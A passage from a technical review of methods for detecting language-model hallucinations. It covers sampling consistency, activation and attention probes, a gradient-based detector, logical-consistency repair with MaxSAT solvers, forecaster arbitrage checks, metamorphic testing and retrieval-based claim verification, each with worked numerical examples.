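If all ten answers wrongly give 1936, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten gave 1937. Majority voting returns 1936 unanimously, and SelfCheckGPT finds that every extra answer supports the original. Drawing more samples won't help, because they come from the same model. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) calls such errors "stubborn hallucinations", meaning wrong answers that a model gives confidently and consistently.

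Combining several sampling scores doesn't remove the problem. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine them in a way that limits false alarms. They first compute the scores for a set of calibration questions that the model answers correctly. For a new question, they turn each score into a p-value:

(1 + calibration questions that score at least as high) / (1 + all calibration questions)

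If 19 of 999 calibration questions score at least as high, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 2%. The method flags a question when its p-values are low enough, with cut-offs that keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit, such as 10%. This limit applies only to right answers, so the method can still miss many wrong ones. For example, ten identical wrong answers have the lowest possible entropy, so every calibration question scores at least as high and the p-value is 100%.

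The limit also doesn't cover every right answer, because Li and colleagues count a calibration question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 samples resemble the reference answer. This excludes questions that the model gets right less consistently.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied what detectors respond to in practice by giving 16 open models multiple-choice questions in several forms, such as with the options reordered. Models with the same accuracy could differ widely in how consistently they answered. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35% of the time on a set of medical questions, but the Llama 2 model changed its answer to 61% of the questions depending on the form, compared with 31% for the Llama 3 model.

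They then computed four detection scores, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, on three sets of questions, for a total of 12 comparisons. The average score differed significantly (at the 5% level) between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six. None of the four scores separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

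Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors detect consistency, not correctness. This is a little too strong, since the detectors did pick up correctness in half of the comparisons. The score based on SelfCheckGPT detected consistency and correctness equally well, with significant differences on two of the three sets for each. Most of the models tested are also old. In addition, a significance test shows only that two averages differ, not how well a score sorts individual answers.

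Researchers usually measure how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers wrongly flagged as the cut-off for flagging changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

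Suppose three wrong answers have entropies of 1.2, 0.9 and 0, and two right answers have entropies of 0.3 and 0. There are six pairs of a wrong answer and a right one. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in four pairs, the lower in one and the same in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The whole shortfall from 1 comes from the wrong answer with an entropy of 0, which the model gave consistently. The AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of answers that are wrong, so most flagged answers can be correct even when the AUROC is high.

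Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, used this measure to compare two kinds of error. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 statements about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model from drawing on the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as "associated", meaning it depended on something the model had learned about that person. Completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", where he lived and worked, would be such an error. The other errors were weakly grounded guesses, such as an arbitrary city for someone the model had hardly encountered in training.

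Researchers sampled five answers to each of several hundred questions and scored their consistency. For both models tested, the score's AUROC was about 0.84 for weakly grounded errors, where the model was guessing, and about 0.62 for associated errors, which come from real associations. Consistency scores are therefore fairly good at detecting guesses but poor at detecting associated errors.

Associated errors, which are harder to catch than weakly grounded ones, made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall but were much more common for well-known people. For the people with the most Wikipedia views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were weakly grounded errors, so associated errors made up about three in ten errors. For the least-viewed people, they made up about one in a hundred.

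Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted errors by whether asking differently helped. They tried up to 30 paraphrases of each question, with several instructions and sampling settings. They called an error a "semantic illusion" if any attempt produced the right answer, and a "confabulation" if the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt. On the remaining questions, the model was never right but expressed doubt at least once. Papers on semantic entropy use "confabulation" for almost the opposite, an arbitrary error that changes from sample to sample.

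When the instructions were only to answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations. When one instruction also allowed "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share with expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%. However, a question was reclassified if the model expressed doubt even once under any wording, so the model may still have answered the original wording confidently.

Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors based on uncertainty. With the answer-only instructions, the detectors missed confabulations about as often as semantic illusions (34% and 36%). When the instructions allowed "I don't know", the detectors missed 50% of the few remaining confabulations and still missed 36% of the semantic illusions, though the rates varied widely between detectors. The detectors gave their highest average scores to answers that expressed doubt, which readers can see without a detector.

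A confabulation in this sense can vary from one answer to the next. If a model gives a different wrong birthday every time, for example, semantic entropy would easily detect the error. This may be why the detectors did no worse on confabulations until the model had a chance to express doubt.

### Errors that follow earlier errors

In a long answer, one false statement can make the next one look more certain. Suppose a model writing a biography gives the wrong university and then names the person's teacher there. Once the university is in the text, the model may assign a high probability to one well-known professor, even though the person never studied there.

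*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy for false claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models. Claude, with web search, identified which claims were false. The table compares the first false claim in each run of errors with the false claims that directly followed another.

| Model size (parameters) | Entropy, first error | Entropy, later errors | Number of first errors | Number of later errors |
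|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later errors, which were nearly four times as numerous in total. The largest model had fewer errors of both kinds and shorter runs of them, but its claims were 1.7 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.1 times for the smallest model.

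These averages cover only false claims, so they don't establish how many a detector would miss. Chakrabarti argues that SelfCheckGPT should have the same weakness because it also relies on the model's own output, but did not test this. SelfCheckGPT may be less affected, since it draws whole new answers from the original prompt. If some of those answers name a different university, they probably won't support the claim about the professor either. The weakness would remain if every new answer repeated the first error.

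### Training a probe on activations

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as writing one. A *probe*, which is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right, needs only one answer or even none. Building one takes four steps:

1. Have the model answer many questions with known answers, and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the activations at a chosen layer, or stage of processing. In Qwen2.5-7B, this gives 3,584 numbers for each token.
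3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from these numbers.
4. For a new question, record the same activations and compute the classifier's score.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability: p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant.

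A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call this a *truth direction* if true statements lie further along it than false ones. Such a direction may not separate true from false in new kinds of statement. Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes trained on plain statements could fail on negated ones, such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", and used two directions instead of one.

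In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks as probes for three models on four sets of questions. When the probes read the answer as well as the question, their AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.94, higher than semantic entropy in all 12 cases. Probes worked better on the middle layers than on the last one. The idea is that middle layers contain signs of confidence that disappear before the output. The full title refers to "representational inconsistencies", but each probe reads only one layer and does not compare layers.

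These probes worked quite well on question sets they weren't trained on. When Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a probe on one set and tested it on the others, the AUROC was mostly between 0.75 and 0.93. But all four sets consist of short factual or exam questions, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the probes would work on long answers or medical advice.

Probes that used only the question, before the model had written anything, had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.87. Adding the answer raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.07. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects how familiar the subject is to the model, though the model may instead have partly determined its answer by the end of the question.

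### Attention to the words that matter

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) built a probe from *attention weights*, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. They treated a question as a set of constraints on the answer. For example, in "Tell me the year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born in", the constraint is the player's name.

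The SAT Probe method records how strongly the last token before the answer attends to each constraint. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, which gives 1,024 attention weights as inputs to a logistic regression. If an answer must satisfy two constraints, such as a book's author and its year of publication, SAT Probe multiplies the probabilities that each is satisfied. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.54, and the lower one shows a designer which constraint is in doubt.

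Higher attention went with more correct answers. Llama 2 13B gave the right birth year for 6% of players in the fifth of cases with the least attention to the player's name, and for 65% in the fifth with the most. Still, SAT Probe predicted errors about as well as the probability the model gave its own answer, and often slightly worse. Combining the two usually predicted errors best.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained one probe on a mixture of subjects, including basketball players, songs and films. It did about as well as separate probes for each subject, but they tested it on other questions from the same datasets, so it is unknown whether it would work on a subject missing from its training. To use SAT Probe, someone must also identify which words are the constraints, which is harder for an ordinary request than for a question built from a template.

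### A gradient test for stubborn errors

Liew and colleagues looked for a signal that would separate stubborn errors from facts. They suggest that a fact learned from many varied sources is robust, so a small disturbance to the model changes little, while a memorized error is brittle. Their method, EPGS, works as follows:

1. The model answers the question, and a separate program picks out the main name in the answer.
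2. The software computes a gradient, g, which describes how small changes to the parameters near the end of the model would affect the probability of that name.
3. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again, as g′.
4. The score is |g| · (1 − cos(g, g′)), where |g| is the length of the first gradient. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

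If |g| is 2 and the cosine is 0.9, the score is 0.2. If the noise turns the gradient further and the cosine drops to 0.4, the score rises to 1.2 and the answer is more suspect.

To test EPGS on stubborn errors, Liew and colleagues drew five answers to each question and kept the questions with highly consistent answers, whether right or wrong. Across two models and three datasets, EPGS had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy cannot distinguish between questions whose five answers all mean the same, so the answers to some of the kept questions must have varied in meaning.

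Semantic entropy also did almost as badly on the full datasets (averaging 0.66) as on the consistent answers (0.64). The experiment is therefore better evidence that EPGS is a good detector in general than that stubborn errors caused semantic entropy's low scores.

It is less clear why EPGS works. The mathematical argument for it assumes the first gradient is zero, but then the score would be zero too. The first gradient also tends to be longer when the model gives the name a low probability, so part of the score probably measures ordinary confidence.

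EPGS is not trained on labelled answers, so it has no trained classifier that might fail on a new subject. On the full datasets, it beat six other methods on trivia, search queries, reading comprehension and arithmetic problems. A designer would still have to choose a cut-off for each use. The method requires access to the model's parameters and suits answers built around a name. Liew and colleagues warn that it may also flag rare facts, because a model may memorize these in the same brittle way as errors.

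### What the activations record

The evidence from probes has two main interpretations. Models may hold information about whether their answers are true without expressing it, or their activations may mainly reflect how they arrived at an answer, especially whether they recalled something about the subject or guessed. Under either interpretation, probes should catch guesses, so telling the two apart requires testing probes on errors that the model produces in the same way as facts.

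Cheang and colleagues ran this test with their two kinds of error. The table gives the AUROC for each detector on Llama 3 8B.

| Detector | Weakly grounded errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
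| Consistency of five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Person's popularity on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every detector did much worse on associated errors. A person's popularity, which contains no information about the model's answer, predicted weakly grounded errors nearly as well as the probes did. This suggests that the probes' high scores come largely from recognizing unfamiliar people. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since attention to a player's name also predicted how well known the player was.

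The experiment's design partly explains the drop for attention, because Cheang and colleagues selected the associated errors by how strongly the model relied on the name. This matters less for the other probes. The researchers also trained models to refuse questions the models would get wrong. Llama refused 82% of new questions of the weakly grounded kind after training on those errors, but only 33% of new questions of the associated kind after training on associated errors.

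Kim and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. Detectors that used internal signals caught confabulations better than semantic illusions, while detectors that relied on the model's words did worst on confabulations. But many of what they call confabulations could be guesses about unfamiliar subjects, which probes should catch under either reading.

The evidence favours the view that activations mainly record recall. EPGS is also consistent with this view, since how firmly a model has learned an answer is different from whether the answer is true. But the evidence is not conclusive, because the best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, clearly better than chance, with only 2,000 training examples. A larger probe or model might do better, and so far the direct test covers two small models and a few facts about people.

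If this view is right, a reassuring score from a probe means that the model has probably learned something about the subject, but it does not confirm that the answer is correct. Probes would still be useful for deciding which questions to send to a stronger model or a search engine, as Bhatnagar and colleagues propose, because they take little compute. The errors they miss will tend to be confident ones about well-known subjects. Repeating the question will not catch these errors. That requires another check, such as looking for a contradiction with the model's answer to a different question, or using a second model that does not share the error.

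## Logical consistency between a model's answers

A model that always says the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1936 will pass any check that only repeats the question, but a different question may expose the error. If the model also says the bridge had not yet opened on New Year's Day 1937, its two answers can't both be right. A verifier can detect the contradiction without knowing when the bridge opened.

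To do so, it needs *constraints*, which state what combinations of answers are possible. Five kinds are common:

| Constraint | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true | "An albatross is an organism" and "An albatross is not an organism" |
| Implication | If the first statement is true, so is the second | If this material is iron, it is metal |
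| Transitivity | Two linked implications give a third | If sparrows are birds and birds have feet, sparrows have feet |
| Exclusivity | Two statements are not both true | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same answer | "Is an eagle a bird?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?" |

Models have broken even simple constraints like these. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether birds have feet, but no when asked whether sparrows have feet.

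### Finding the cheapest repair

A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, so a system that wants to correct it has to choose. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, made this choice by adding up the cost of each possible correction. Their system works as follows:

1. It asks the model a batch of yes-or-no questions and stores each answer as a "belief". A belief has a sentence, a label and a weight that reflects the model's confidence, such as ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9).
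2. It applies constraints that people have supplied in advance, each with a penalty for breaking it. "If X is a dog, X has a tail" might have a penalty of 0.8.
3. A solver looks for the set of labels with the lowest total cost, counting the weight of every belief it flips and the penalty of every constraint that remains broken. This is a *weighted MaxSAT* problem, which Z3 can solve.
4. When the system asks the next batch of questions, it includes three stored beliefs with each one. Macaw wrongly said that a swallow has gills, but gave the right answer when reminded that a swallow is not a fish.

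Kassner and colleagues measured inconsistency as

τ = (constraints whose condition is believed but whose conclusion is not) / (constraints whose condition is believed)

and consistency as 1 − τ. If the conditions of 40 constraints are believed and 10 of their conclusions are not, τ is 0.25. A system could avoid breaking any "if" rule by rejecting every statement, since no condition would then hold. To discourage this, they added weaker rules in the other direction, such as that anything with a tail must be a dog, a cat or one of the other animals listed.

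The repair with the lowest total penalty can be the wrong one. Suppose a model answers that a whale is a mammal (weight 0.9), is a fish (0.6) and has gills (0.6). The constraints are that mammals are not fish, mammals have no gills and fish have gills, and violating any of them adds a penalty of 1.

| Repair | Cost of flips | Cost of broken constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three beliefs | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
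| Reject "mammal" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reject "fish" and "gills" | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Reject "fish" only | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Reject "gills" only | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 |

The other combinations also have penalties above 0.9, so the solver rejects "mammal", the only correct belief and the one with the highest weight. τ falls from 2/3 to 0, but none of the answers is now right.

Kassner and colleagues saw this happen with questions about rats. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak constraints linked those answers to being a cat, and together they outweighed the strong constraint against it, so the solver marked "a rat is a cat" as true.

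Most repairs were better than this. For example, Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". On 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, the constraints raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 69.3% to 85.8%. Including stored beliefs with the questions as well raised F1 only slightly, to 86.6%.

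This was a favourable case, because most of Macaw's errors were false statements that it accepted as true, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The solver therefore usually had plenty of correct beliefs to use in ruling out the false ones. It would probably do worse with a model that was wrong about basic categories, since so many other constraints depend on them. Reminders can also spread an early mistake. When the system reminded Macaw of its wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, it then answered that a poodle is not a dog.

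### Inferring the constraints

The 2,612 constraints in BeliefBank came from existing databases of general knowledge, and people had to select and filter many of them by hand. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with the judgments of a second model, trained for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the paper's method, ConCoRD, the model being checked generates several answers to each question, the second model compares answers in pairs, and a MaxSAT solver chooses one answer per question.

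In one of their examples, the first model's top answer is Tbilisi for both the capital of Georgia and the capital of Afghanistan. To see how ConCoRD corrects this, suppose the model gives these probabilities:

- For Afghanistan, 0.6 for Tbilisi and 0.4 for Kabul.
- For Georgia, 0.8 for Tbilisi and 0.2 for Atlanta.

ConCoRD multiplies the odds of the chosen answers, p/(1 − p). If the second model is 90% sure that two of them contradict each other, it also multiplies by 0.1. Choosing Tbilisi twice scores 1.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.6, while Kabul and Tbilisi score 0.67 × 4 = 2.7. The other two combinations score below 0.4, so the answer for Afghanistan changes to Kabul. (The full method also has a setting for how far to trust each model.)

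On the BeliefBank facts, ConCoRD raised F1 from 83% to 91% for the same size of Macaw. The hand-gathered constraints reached only 86% in the same set-up, perhaps because ConCoRD discards relations that the second model is unsure about. (The starting score was higher than in the BeliefBank paper, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.)

The gains were smaller on questions about photographs. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another, although always choosing the better of each model's top two answers would have given 82.4% and 88.2%. ConCoRD can't help if none of the proposed answers is right. It is also partly an external check, since it relies on a second model to detect contradictions, and the best second model differed from task to task.

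### Betting against a forecaster

Consistency checks are especially attractive for forecasts because nobody can look up the right answer yet. Suppose a model gives a 0.6 probability that an event will happen and a 0.5 probability that it won't. If these are the prices of two bets that each pay 1 for a win, someone who sells both receives 1.1 and pays out exactly 1, because exactly one bet will win. The seller gains 0.1 whatever happens.

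Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score, the *arbitrage metric*, which is the largest profit a trader could guarantee. In their market, a trader who moves a probability from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. They chose this rule because simple bets would treat every gap of 0.1 alike. In the example, the trader moves the probabilities from 0.6 and 0.5 to about 0.55 and 0.45, and earns about 0.01 either way. If the forecasts were instead 0.89 and 0.01, which also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, the guaranteed profit would be about 0.057. The larger profit makes sense because an error matters more at a stated probability of 1%, where the event should almost never happen.

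Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites.

They then compared several forecasters' consistency with their accuracy on questions that had since been settled. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

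| Check | Requirement | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

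The conditional check tracked accuracy well, but some of the others hardly did. Part of the overall correlation comes from stronger models being better in general. The error rate on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those of the arbitrage metric. A second consistency metric had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show which of a forecaster's predictions are wrong.

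To test whether inconsistency caused the inaccuracy, Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini forecast related questions, then replaced its answers with the ones the trader would move them to. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to correct them, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate. A forecaster can also pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question.

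### Constraints on the next word

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question depends partly on how it was trained to respond to users. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested base models more directly, using the probabilities they assign to possible next words. A sensible word often has a low probability because many other words would also fit, so the researchers rescaled each probability to estimate whether the word is a reasonable continuation.

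In one example, a very small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". Rescaling turned these into 0.58 and 0.001. The negation constraint requires exactly one of the two statements to be true, which has a probability of 0.58 × 0.999 + 0.42 × 0.001, or about 0.58. The model passes because this is above 50%, the rate at which tossing a coin for each statement would satisfy the constraint. Coin tosses would satisfy an implication 75% of the time, so the pass mark there is 75%.

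Across 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only 16% to 23% of the negation examples passed. For exclusivity between places, such as Paris not being in both France and Germany, 9% to 32% passed. Larger models often did worse on implication and transitivity. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of transitivity examples that passed fell from 81% for the smallest model to 40% for the largest.

These results probably reflect wording as much as knowledge. The larger models tended to give a higher probability to a specific fact, such as that a golden retriever is a dog, than to its broader consequence, that it is a mammal. People write this way too, since "dog" is the natural word there. Similarly, a model that gives "airplane" a low probability after both "is" and "is not" fails the negation test without asserting anything false. Rescaling is meant to correct for this but may not do so fully.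 Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

### Changing the question

Metamorphic testing, which Xin used on answer matchers, extends the same idea to any task a model performs. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. The software engineers T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu introduced the method in 1998. Terragni explains that testers can apply one relation, such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer", to any number of inputs without labelling the right outputs.

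In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such relations from 44 earlier papers. They implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two things in a text are related. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, though the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

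Researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults and 38% were false alarms. The false alarms often occurred because the input had been changed too much. One program that added spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", so a different answer did not indicate a fault in the model. In other cases, both answers were acceptable. David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", but the software counted a switch between "singer" and "author" as a violation.

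Because the test data came with right answers, Cho and colleagues could also count what the method missed. Out of every 100 tests, roughly:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53 | 27 |
| Relation violated | 11 | 10 |

The relations flagged only 10 of the 37 wrong answers. Some of the 37 may have been right answers in different words, but this doesn't explain the low rate, because the relations also flagged only about a fifth of the wrong answers on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. That task has only three possible answers, which software can compare exactly. In most cases, the model made matching mistakes on the original and changed inputs.

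These tests therefore give only weak evidence about whether a single answer is correct, whether or not they find a violation. The violation rate is more useful for monitoring. Terragni suggests running the same tests whenever a model or its prompt changes. Most false alarms will recur each time, so a sudden rise in violations suggests that something has got worse.

Today's best models are far more accurate, but they still give different results on closely related questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. A group's strict score is the chance that, when four of the six answers to each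 question are drawn at random, all the drawn answers are right for all four questions.

Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a group six times and gets only one answer wrong. It is right on 23 of 24 tries, or 96%. But only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the question it missed leave out the wrong answer, so its strict score for the group is 33%. This is how the five best models could be right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but average only 86% on the strict score.

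GPT-6.2 Astra had the best strict score, 92%. It was right on 97.8% of single tries and had a 97.5% chance of answering the same question correctly four times in a row. The last two figures are close because, on a given question, it was nearly always right every time or wrong every time, so repeating a question would expose very few of its errors. Asking a variant might expose more, because for the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any error had errors on only one of the four questions.

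Kelly and colleagues scored every answer against a known right one, so they did not test whether variants could serve as a check. The right answer can also change from one variant to the next, so a verifier would need to know how the answers should be related. The error rates are higher than users should expect on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

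### When answers agree and are still wrong

All these methods need a person or another model to supply the constraints, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of statements. Checking transitivity for every ordered set of three among 100 statements means examining nearly a million sets. Cheng and colleagues point out that making a model more consistent in one way may not make it more consistent in others, as Paleka and colleagues found with forecasts.

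Ordinary language often leaves it unclear whether two answers conflict. Someone who answers "yes" to "Is an albatross not an organism?" may well mean that it is one. Kassner and colleagues give an example of "irrational" answers in which a model called oxygen colourless and then blue. Both answers can be true, because oxygen gas is colourless and liquid oxygen is pale blue, although the model's later answer that the gas plants produce is green is harder to defend. General rules can also mislead a verifier. "Birds can fly" is a reasonable thing to say, but a verifier that treats it as a strict implication will reject the correct answer that penguins can't fly.

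False answers can also be logically consistent with each other. A model that has learned the wrong opening year for the Golden Gate Bridge may answer that the bridge opened in 1936, that it was already open on New Year's Day 1937, and that its fiftieth anniversary fell in 1986. These answers don't contradict each other because they all follow from the same mistake.

A few answers confirmed from outside the model can make the constraints more useful. In a small experiment with BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues had a person correct the wrong beliefs left after the first tenth of the questions, about six on average. By the end, F1 and consistency had each risen two percentage points more than the corrections alone would explain, because the solver could use the corrected beliefs to judge others.

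## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

Exposing a set of false answers that agree with one another takes information from outside the model, and the most obvious source is what people have already written. A retrieval-based check searches documents for passages about each claim in an answer, then has a model judge whether the passages support it. This is an external check, although language models usually carry out most of the steps:

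1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Set aside claims that no document could confirm or refute.
4. Search for passages about each remaining claim.
5. Judge whether the passages support the claim.
6. Combine the verdicts into one for the whole answer.

Some systems merge the first three steps or take them in a different order.

In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, whose approach later methods followed. It splits a biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and scores the biography by the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search in SAFE. They also set a target number of facts, because otherwise a model could score well by writing very little. VeriScore, which Yixiao Song and colleagues introduced the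 same year, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and keeps any conditions of time and place in those claims.

The ibuprofen answer would enter such a pipeline as about five claims, and each can cause a different problem:

| Claim | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ibuprofen was patented in 1961 | One page dates the application to 1961 and another dates the grant to 1962, so the verdict depends on which page the search returns |
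| The UK limit for ibuprofen without a prescription is 1,200 mg a day | If the splitter drops "UK" or "without a prescription", the search may return a different limit |
| This limit equals three 400 mg tablets a day | The NHS page supports the claim, but a reader may take all three at once |
| Ibuprofen is gentler on the stomach than aspirin | A passage about both drugs may not compare them at the same kind of dose |
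| You should be fine taking ibuprofen for your back | No document describes the reader, so the software sets the claim aside |

If the other four claims pass, the answer scores 100%, even though the software did not check the sentence most likely to harm someone. The score is misleading unless it comes with a list of what the software left unchecked.

### Splitting an answer into claims

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties of a good split of a sentence into claims. Each claim should follow from the original sentence, make sense alone, be verifiable, and be about the size the verifier handles best. Together, the claims should cover everything in the sentence that evidence could settle.

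Methods differ greatly in how finely they split answers into claims. When Magomere and colleagues had the same small model split long answers from Microsoft Copilot, FActScore's instructions produced an average of 73 claims per answer and VeriScore's produced 28. If one rejected claim is enough to reject an answer, then at the 5% rate of independent false rejects assumed earlier, an entirely correct answer would pass 24% of the time when split into 28 claims but only 2% of the time when split into 73. Scoring by the share of claims that pass avoids this problem, but it gives a drug's patent date as much weight as its maximum dose.

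Magomere and colleagues trained a model to split sentences and rewarded it partly for whether the verifier's combined verdict was right. Across six test settings, the whole check averaged an F1 of 71.8%, compared with 69.8% with VeriScore's instructions and 65.5% with FActScore's.

The splitter is usually a language model too, so it can change what it copies. Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that if a splitter turns a false claim into a true one, the answer's score goes up. For example, if the ibuprofen answer had given the limit as 2,100 mg, a model that had learned the right figure might write 1,200 mg in the extracted claim, and the check would miss the error. GPT-4.1 made similar changes when it passed text to NSVIF's checking programs. Huang therefore tests whether the original text supports each claim and whether the claims together cover the original. Huang also measures how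 much the claims overlap, because repeating a true claim in different words raises the score too.

### Small claims and their context

Small claims are easier to search for and judge, but they lose information that the rest of the sentence supplied. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) give the example of a sentence that mentions Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. Splitting it at "and" leaves "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which a search engine cannot match to a person. Their software detects the unresolved pronoun and replaces it with Einstein's name. The repaired claim is still ambiguous in the same way as the one about the patent, since Einstein won the 1921 prize but received it in 1922.

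Conditions are harder to restore than names. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) use the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Without its conditions, the claim would be wrong for many other years. VeriScore keeps the conditions in the claim, so one wrong year makes the whole claim count as false. TriQua stores the core claim that France has a population of 64.5 million and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. The verifier judges all three parts together and marks the ones that are wrong, so an answer with the wrong year still gets two points out of three. This can be too generous, because an answer that gave the right ibuprofen limit for the wrong country would also keep most of its points.

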